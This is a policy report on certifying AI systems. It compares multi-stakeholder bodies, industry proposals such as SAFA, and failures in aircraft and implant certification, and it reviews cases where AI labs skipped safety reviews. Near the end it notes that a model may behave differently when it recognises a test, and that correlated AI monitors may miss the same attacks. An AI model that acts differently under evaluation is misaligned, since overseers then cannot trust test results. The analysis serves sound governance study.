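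Chambers also need rules about who can join. A vendor could pay for seven friendly patients' groups to join, and they would outnumber the original six. The body should therefore require its members to disclose their funding, and it should refuse groups that depend on a company from another chamber.

Even honest chambers can have unequal influence in practice. A vendor can send a paid engineer to every meeting, while a small charity may have nobody free to read a 300-page draft. Paying for the charity's time and its own technical adviser might help it more than an extra vote. And if vendors supply most of the body's budget, they can block decisions by threatening to leave, even if the voting rules give them no veto.

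### Thirty years of balanced voting in forestry

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, certifies forests and wood products using a system much like this one. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. In practice a motion needs support from all three chambers, so timber companies and environmental groups can't outvote each other.

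FSC members vote on the rules, but separate certification companies inspect the forests, consult local people and decide whether a forest passes. The business that wants the certificate usually hires and pays the certifier, a conflict of interest that the balanced chambers don't remove.

The FSC soon had rivals with closer ties to industry. The American paper industry's trade association started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, and European forest owners led the creation of another scheme, PEFC, in 1999. PEFC now covers considerably more forest than the FSC. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative later separated from the trade association and divided its own board equally among environmental, social and economic members, so an outsider can no longer learn much about how the schemes differ by counting board seats.

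Studies of the FSC's effects have mixed results:

- Zwerts and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, put camera traps in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the FSC areas, and those heavier than 100 kg 2.7 times as often.
- Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, estimated that certification reduced deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008.
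- Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) found no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*
- Villalobos, Coria and Nordén (2018), in *Has Forest Certification Reduced Forest Degradation in Sweden?*, found no significant effect on three environmental measures in small private forests. The FSC and PEFC both operate in Sweden.

These studies mostly compare certified forests with uncertified ones, so they don't show that the FSC does better than its industry-run rivals. They also can't show whether its voting system caused the good results in Indonesia and central Africa. Companies that already manage their forests well may be more likely to seek certification, and researchers can only partly correct for this.

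Giving stakeholders balanced votes hasn't satisfied all of them either. Greenpeace International, which had helped found the FSC, left in 2018 because it thought certifiers applied the rules unevenly. The best lesson for AI is probably that if a triage vendor can choose between a strict certificate and an easier one, a well-designed strict scheme will protect patients only if hospitals or the law require it.

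### California's working groups

California came close to giving stakeholders votes on AI standards. The June 2026 version of SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission. If it had decided by simple majority, no group would have had a veto. The two members from AI businesses would have needed two allies to win a vote, as would the two members for civil society and workers. When those pairs disagreed, the academic and the two state officials would have decided the outcome.

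Under the law as signed, the working groups are meant "to solicit stakeholder input" on safety standards, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Government Operations Agency could identify a standard as suitable even if every consumer group objected. A public agency makes the decision and consults stakeholders, so the process counts as multi-stakeholder review in this report's sense only if the agency gives those groups a defined say.

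### The proposal for an AI version of FINRA

The most prominent proposal for a new certifying body came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA's members fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

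The body Hassabis proposes would at first test frontier models that developers voluntarily submit up to 30 days before release. It would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

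Demis Hassabis has proposed an AI watchdog funded mostly by industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis wants the watchdog to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. It would then be more technically independent than a body that relied on developers' tests.

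Hassabis's proposal is better described as an industry-funded body with outside members than as a multi-stakeholder one. The board could count as multi-stakeholder on a generous reading, because it would include several expert and affected groups. But the open-source developers would be there as makers of AI, and he doesn't propose seats for patients, workers or consumers. He writes that "every part of society" should help settle the larger questions about AI's future, but gives the public no defined role in deciding which risks are acceptable.

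### What the companies did next

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began discussing such a body after Hassabis's essay appeared, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report on Scripps News. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was also considering an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on Hassabis's idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

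The plan for federal oversight then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same report, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the order. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

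The three companies decided to go ahead without the government. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there is no reliable public report that it has launched.

SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, certify outside auditors, write rules for reporting incidents, and define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. 李 reports that the working group was still debating whether SAFA should run its own tests, since the federal government's CAISI already does some. The group also had not settled who could join. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

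The companies have considered outsiders to run it and have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy under President Biden, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though 李 notes that the companies had not yet contacted everyone on their list.

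Distinguished leaders would improve SAFA, but they wouldn't replace the legal powers that make FINRA effective. Stan notes that the companies have not explained how SAFA would enforce anything. If a developer can leave after failing a test, SAFA has much less power than FINRA.

The power to certify auditors could also create a new conflict of interest. If SAFA's founders controlled who could work as an auditor, an auditor that was strict with one developer might risk losing all the developers as clients. Independent members should therefore decide certification cases, and no company that the auditor has assessed should have a vote.

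The US government has been developing the White House Accord, which leaves each company to hire its own auditor. In early December the six signatories agreed to aim to hire auditors by 31 December and to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines are more definite than SAFA's, but the accord gives no outside group a say in choosing the auditor.

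Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is still asking for more than either arrangement offers. On 30 November he called for government-approved testing and outside audits that could block a deployment, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Rivals would be competent and eager to find faults, but the industry would still be reviewing itself.

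| Arrangement | Who has a say | Who decides on the standard | What kind of body it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813's commission, dropped in August 2026 | AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers and state officials | The commission | Multi-stakeholder |
| SB 813's working groups | AI experts and engineers, with other groups consulted "as appropriate" | The Government Operations Agency | Public agency with stakeholder advice |
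| Hassabis's proposal | Independent experts, industry, government and open-source developers | A board with an independent majority | Industry-funded body with outside members |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided | Undecided | Industry body, perhaps with outside leaders |
| White House Accord | Each company and the auditor it hires | The company, until the signatories agree common standards | Company controls with an outside auditor |

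### Would it take too long?

A body of competing groups can be slow. FSC members approved a major revision of their principles in 2012, but the FSC didn't finish the international indicators for applying them until 2015. A frontier developer may release several models in that time.

Certification should separate decisions that can wait from those that can't. The tolerable rate of missed heart attacks doesn't have to change whenever a vendor updates its software, so stakeholders could reconsider it every few years. Technical staff could update the tests more often, perhaps every quarter, as Hassabis suggests. If a serious fault appeared, the certifier could suspend the certificate immediately and explain the decision to the stakeholders afterwards.

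Having no agreed procedure can also cause delay. In June 2026, a government export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Axios reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. A standing body with published deadlines might have been faster.

### Who would capture it?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. CNA quotes him as arguing that the real dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute makes a milder criticism in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that the companies also have commercial reasons to worry about cheaper competitors. A Mozilla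 report in September put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this avoids the charge that big companies are using regulation to hold back small ones. The exemption does protect a small startup, but the standards body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, so a competitor four months behind could be exempt or not depending on where the body set the threshold.

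Gomez and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with SAFA's founders, so they have commercial interests too, but the objection is still a good one. A body could respond by capping each company's share of its budget, publishing its reasons for the threshold, and giving smaller developers and affected groups enough votes to block a change. A single open-source representative on a large board could explain the problem but probably couldn't prevent it.

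### Would everyone settle for a weak standard?

Suppose the strictest limits on missed emergencies that five vendors would accept are one, one, two, three and ten in 1,000. If all five have to agree, the strictest possible standard is ten in 1,000. If three are enough, it is two in 1,000. But in a voluntary scheme the most reluctant vendor can leave, and the stricter standard would then not cover the vendor patients have most reason to worry about.

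AI companies also disagree about much more than numbers. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had no consensus on what the standards should be, and ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether. Putting patients and workers on the body would add people who want stricter standards, but it wouldn't stop a company from leaving.

One partial solution is to set a minimum and allow stricter levels above it. A hospital could then buy only from vendors that meet a higher level, much as a furniture company can insist on FSC wood. Amodei also wants federal law to set national minimum safeguards that states could exceed. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and calls for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Of these measures, only a binding minimum would cover reluctant vendors.

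### Who would be responsible?

If patients' representatives, a laboratory, a public agency and the vendor all helped approve an assistant, each could blame the others when it failed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessment needs a "clear allocation of responsibilities" to avoid becoming a box-ticking exercise. She also wants developers to be required to fix the faults assessors find.

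Broad principles don't settle who is responsible for a particular harm. Hassabis supports the Dumfries House Principles for AI, launched on 4 December. They hold that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). That is a reasonable aim, but an injured patient would still not know whether the vendor, the hospital or the model's developer should answer for a missed heart attack.

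A body with many stakeholders can still give each task to a named party. The stakeholders would be responsible for the limit on missed emergencies, the laboratory for its measurements and the certifier for its decision. The vendor would remain responsible for its product and the hospital for how it used the product. If the assistant missed five emergencies in 1,000 after the laboratory had reported fewer than one, investigators would start with the laboratory's work and any changes since the test. If it missed as many as the standard allowed, the stakeholders would have to defend the limit they chose. It would be much harder to assign responsibility if the stakeholders had also voted on the certificate.

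## What happened when aircraft and medical implants were certified by shortcut?

After two earlier disasters, investigators had to work out which of several responsible parties had failed. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that a manufacturer had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Both products had passed certification. Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking for the aircraft regulator, and an outside certifier had audited the implant maker for about a decade.

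### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

An American airliner can't enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part itself, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to qualified people in the industry. It has done this for more than 50 years.

Under a programme that the FAA set up in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who act on the agency's behalf. During the Boeing 737 MAX's certification, these employees were called "authorized representatives". Boeing employed them, but they had to represent the FAA when judging whether a design met a rule. In ISO/IEC's terms, the first party, Boeing, did the assessment and a public authority issued the certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing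 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA meant to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. By late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, about a third. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017, when it certified the aircraft, it had delegated all 91. These figures come from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, as reported in The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

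The systems that the FAA let Boeing approve included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it gave final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing wrote software called MCAS to compensate by automatically pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

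In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds, but only part of the FAA learned of the change.

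| Information | Who had it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing, including four authorized representatives | The FAA |
| Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016 | Boeing and the FAA's test pilots | The FAA engineer who recommended delegating MCAS, and the FAA official who let Boeing remove it from the pilots' manual |
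| A revised hazard assessment rated a reaction time above 10 seconds as catastrophic | Boeing | The FAA |
| In 2016 an authorized representative worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | Boeing | The FAA |
| MCAS existed | Boeing and the FAA | Most airline pilots |

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, as federal guidelines allowed. Its own simulator test gave it reason to doubt this, but it did not have to tell the FAA about the test. The House committee acknowledges that some of the representatives' omissions broke no FAA rule. The equivalent for the triage assistant would be a vendor's engineer who acts for the certifier, knows that nurses often overlook a wrong rating, and does not have to report it.

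The FAA later invited an international panel to review the certification. The panel had an independent chair, and its 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel concluded in its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's certification activities for it were adequate.

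Certification failed because information was withheld, and delegation then made that information much harder to discover. The FAA engineer recommended delegating the review of MCAS to Boeing without knowing how powerful the system had become. If he had known, he might well have kept the review at the FAA, since the programme reserved risky new designs for the agency.

The review's narrow scope also contributed. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the rules required a fresh assessment only of what had changed and what the changes affected. The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it did not require anyone to analyse how all the aircraft's systems would interact.

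### How MCAS disappeared from pilot training

Boeing wanted experienced 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. Southwest Airlines, a key customer, had demanded this. If the FAA had seen MCAS as a significant new system, it might have required that training.

Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual within hours of approving the more powerful version of the software. The official who agreed thought MCAS still worked as Boeing had originally designed it. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The FAA board that evaluated Boeing's proposed training was not fully aware of MCAS either, and the international panel found that the board could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

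### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a new sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The plane landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log.

The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died while recovering bodies.

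In January 2019 the FAA carried out its first detailed analysis of MCAS. Several of its certification engineers said this was the first time they had been shown how the whole system worked. Boeing aimed to finish a software redesign by 12 April, but on 10 March another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

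The FAA and Boeing don't deserve all the blame. A repair company had supplied Lion Air with a faulty sensor, and a fuller log entry might have saved the second crew. Some commentators also blamed the pilots' inexperience, although both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Still, certification is supposed to allow for broken sensors and confused crews. A safety case that relies on pilots reacting within four seconds is weak if the manufacturer has removed the relevant system from their manual.

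### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record. According to the international panel, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and the United States had recorded only one airline passenger death in more than a decade. Most aviation authorities delegate because a manufacturer's engineers often know a design better than any official could. The panel found that even extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is sufficiently engaged.

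In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, the Republican leaders of the House committee stressed that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that now needed re-evaluation. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, accepted that the companies and the regulator might have complied, as they claimed, but concluded that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months proved the system was broken.

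The safety record is a strong argument against abolishing delegation, but it doesn't show that the FAA was right to delegate all 91 plans. Many of the aircraft in that record were certified before the current programme existed. The record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and accident investigation, so delegation alone can't explain it.

Some authorized representatives, the people with delegated powers, also reported pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Yet some still raised the right concerns inside Boeing. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which is what happened on both flights that crashed.

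Giving all the certification work back to the FAA would not have been enough, because a regulator can come under the same pressure as a manufacturer's employees, though less directly. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA staff, 56% of those in the certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

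### The reform of 2020

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) attributes this bipartisan law to the committee's investigation.

The act kept delegation but made it harder for manufacturers to withhold information from the FAA. They must now give the FAA safety-critical information about large airliners, including the workings and possible failures of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate certain decisions about critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work.

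These rules would have required Boeing to disclose what MCAS did and the FAA to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the decision. A certificate for an AI system could impose a similar duty to report problems without being asked.

The FAA also had an outside board examine the repaired software. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the board as an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing. But Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, during this second certification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, Boeing could still affect an official test of the assumption about pilot reactions that had proved wrong in the crashes.

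The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit, but two were still open in June 2026. One is to update the rule for changed aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. The other concerns the FAA group that reviews operations and training.

### An independent certifier at the implant factory

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had an outside certifier, which might seem like the solution after the MAX crashes. European law required manufacturers to involve a notified body before selling breast implants, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

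TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. Such an audit can show that a factory has a sensible procedure for using approved silicone, but not what is inside any particular implant unless the auditor also tests the product.

PIP used cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade material, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and falsified records before the auditors arrived. The auditors never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected.

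French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased. By then, surgeons had fitted PIP implants in hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. A French court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

The certifier could have caught PIP without any chemical testing, by comparing the company's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales. To use invented figures, suppose a company sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. If its suppliers' invoices show that it bought only ten tonnes, about two-thirds of the gel must have come from somewhere else. To get past this check, a manufacturer would have to forge invoices that a supplier could contradict.

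The audits of PIP failed because their scope was narrow and the inspections were announced. PIP also withheld information, but an audit should be able to cope with a client that lies. PIP chose and paid its certifier, which can encourage leniency, but making the certifier more independent would not have been enough. An incorruptible auditor who made the same appointments and looked at the same documents would have seen the same tidy factory. The Gujarat reform combined greater auditor independence with unannounced visits to repeat the auditors' measurements.

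### What the courts said the certifier owed

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the firm would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law had required of the certifier. The answer came on 16 February 2017, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017):

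- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- The purpose of its involvement was to protect the people who would use the devices.
- National law would decide when a certifier at fault had to compensate them.

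The duty to respond to evidence gave little protection against a careful fraud, because a certifier that doesn't test implants or read invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would require it to do so. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reports that the judgment also left the industry unsure whether unannounced audits were needed.

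Leaving liability to national law meant similar patients could get different results. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. By then, every German court that had heard such a case had found it not liable.

In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months after the European ruling.

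TÜV Rheinland had a serious defence, that PIP had deceived it and that the law did not require the checks Schmitt wanted. But if the law did not require those checks, it looked like poor protection for patients, who had no way of knowing that a certifier could approve implants without opening one.

### How the EU closed the gap

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and test samples. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and began applying in May 2021, made this mandatory. A notified body must now visit a manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and, during the visit, test a sample of the devices or of the production.

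For the highest-risk devices, auditors also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material the company bought or made matches the number of devices it produced. Essentially the same check could have exposed PIP. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

The minimum of one surprise visit in five years is still low. If a visitor could see a fraud on half of all working days, one visit has a 50% chance of finding it. Yearly visits would raise that chance to about 97% over the same five years (1 − 0.5^5). But even rare surprise visits force a dishonest company to hide its fraud every day, which is much harder than hiding it before a scheduled visit.

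### How far the comparison with AI goes

Both cases were found by looking for disasters, and thousands of other products passed through the same systems without one. They are good evidence of how certification can fail, but not of how often it does. There is also no evidence that any frontier developer has committed a fraud like PIP's.

Aircraft and implants have much more stable designs than AI systems. An airline can fly the same approved model for decades, and a laboratory can compare an implant with its written specification. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and nobody can fully specify how it should behave. MCAS is the closest parallel to AI, because Boeing changed it substantially during certification while parts of the FAA kept relying on the old description.

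Failure rates are also easier to measure in aviation. Crashes are impossible to miss, and investigators can usually reconstruct them from flight recorders. To establish safety, engineers combine the known failure rates of parts. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 10 billion. Regulators couldn't rely on counting crashes in tests, because it would take about 7.5 million crash-free flights to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate was below one in 2.5 million.

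No such calculation works for a frontier model yet. Two AI monitors that each miss one attack in 100 might miss the same attacks, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which silicone can't do in a laboratory. In this it resembles PIP's staff, who knew when the inspectors were coming.

The certifiers in these cases had much more legal power than most AI evaluators. Boeing could not have sold the MAX to American airlines without the FAA's certificate, and PIP needed a notified body's approval to sell implants in Europe. An AI evaluator may miss the same kinds of problems that the FAA or TÜV Rheinland missed, and have less power to act on the problems it finds.

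AI can be easier to retest and withdraw than an implant. A second laboratory can rerun thousands of test cases on an exact copy of a triage assistant, while testing the gel in an implant usually means cutting it open. If the assistant proves dangerous and runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can switch it off in every hospital within hours, whereas surgeons had to operate on patients to remove PIP's implants.

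## Which AI deployments went ahead with review skipped, shortened or narrowed?

The public knows about skipped AI reviews mostly from employees, reporters, trial witnesses and the companies themselves, and the companies dispute much of it. Few outsiders have had the kind of access to an AI company that let congressional investigators read Boeing's internal documents and French inspectors search the implant factory.

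### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that they had agreed on capability thresholds, and that any model crossing one would go to the board before its first release for a review of what it could do. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and a large user of its models, so the review involved no third party.

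In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The joint board had not approved the test. The users did not know about it, and OpenAI had advised against it, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, also testified in 2026 that the test came before the board's evaluation, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

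Microsoft first told The New York Times in 2024 that the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models. It then acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand. Because of that acknowledgment, this is the best-established case of a skipped review at a frontier developer.

Campbell said the model did not present a huge risk, and nobody has publicly traced an injury to the test. She objected to the precedent because she wanted the companies to follow their safety process reliably before the technology became more powerful. Her objection is sound, because a review that a company can bypass whenever it thinks a model is harmless adds little to the company's own opinion. If OpenAI did advise against the test, its agreement with Microsoft evidently gave OpenAI no practical way to stop it.

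### What Altman told OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's directors were supposed to oversee the company, but they depended on its chief executive, Sam Altman, for much of their information. In winter 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India.

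After leaving the board, Toner said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). Directors who believe that a committee has approved three features have no reason to ask about the two it hasn't approved. But this doesn't show that OpenAI released those two features without approval.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner in 2024 that an outside law firm had reviewed the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and concluded that product safety concerns were not the reason for it. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether Altman's statement about the three features was accurate.

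### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Some of these complaints came up in sworn testimony when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

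Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, claiming that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. He put this to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reports that he was assuming Molo's facts were true. His answer therefore adds no evidence that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review.

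Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Natasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. It is unclear whether a formal review of ChatGPT was due, as no witness is reported to have identified a rule that required the board's approval.

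Many of these people had interests in the outcome. Musk owned xAI, a competing AI company, and Zilis works for another of his companies and has four children with him. Murati also runs a rival AI company, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

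Altman rejected Musk's central claim, that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal a charity" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The testimony about the safety board is still evidence, but no court has found that Altman lied about it or that GPT-4 Turbo went unreviewed.

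### GPT-4o and its launch date

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology. The following spring, some members of its safety team felt pressure to rush GPT-4o through a new testing protocol in time for a May launch, three people told The Washington Post. The protocol was meant to catch catastrophic risks, such as the model helping users build biological weapons. The Post reported that the testing took a single week.

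OpenAI invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before safety testing began. One employee said the company "basically failed at the process" (Ayag, *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*). Sources told Fortune (2024) that there was relentless pressure to introduce products, and Fortune noted that OpenAI had timed the launch to upstage Google.

OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. It had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to run tests. This defence is relevant because extra testers can run the same number of tests in less time. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, testers who run 3,000 conversations have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, whether they take a week or a month. If the deadline limits them to 1,000 conversations,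 the chance falls to 63%.

More testers can't speed up everything, however, including investigating strange results, thinking of new attacks and retesting the model after the developer fixes a fault. The employees' complaint makes most sense for that kind of work, but they were anonymous and OpenAI did not publish a log of the testing, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work the company left undone.

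OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. In it, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest rating its own framework allowed for a release. So by OpenAI's account, the model met the standard for release even though the tests were rushed.

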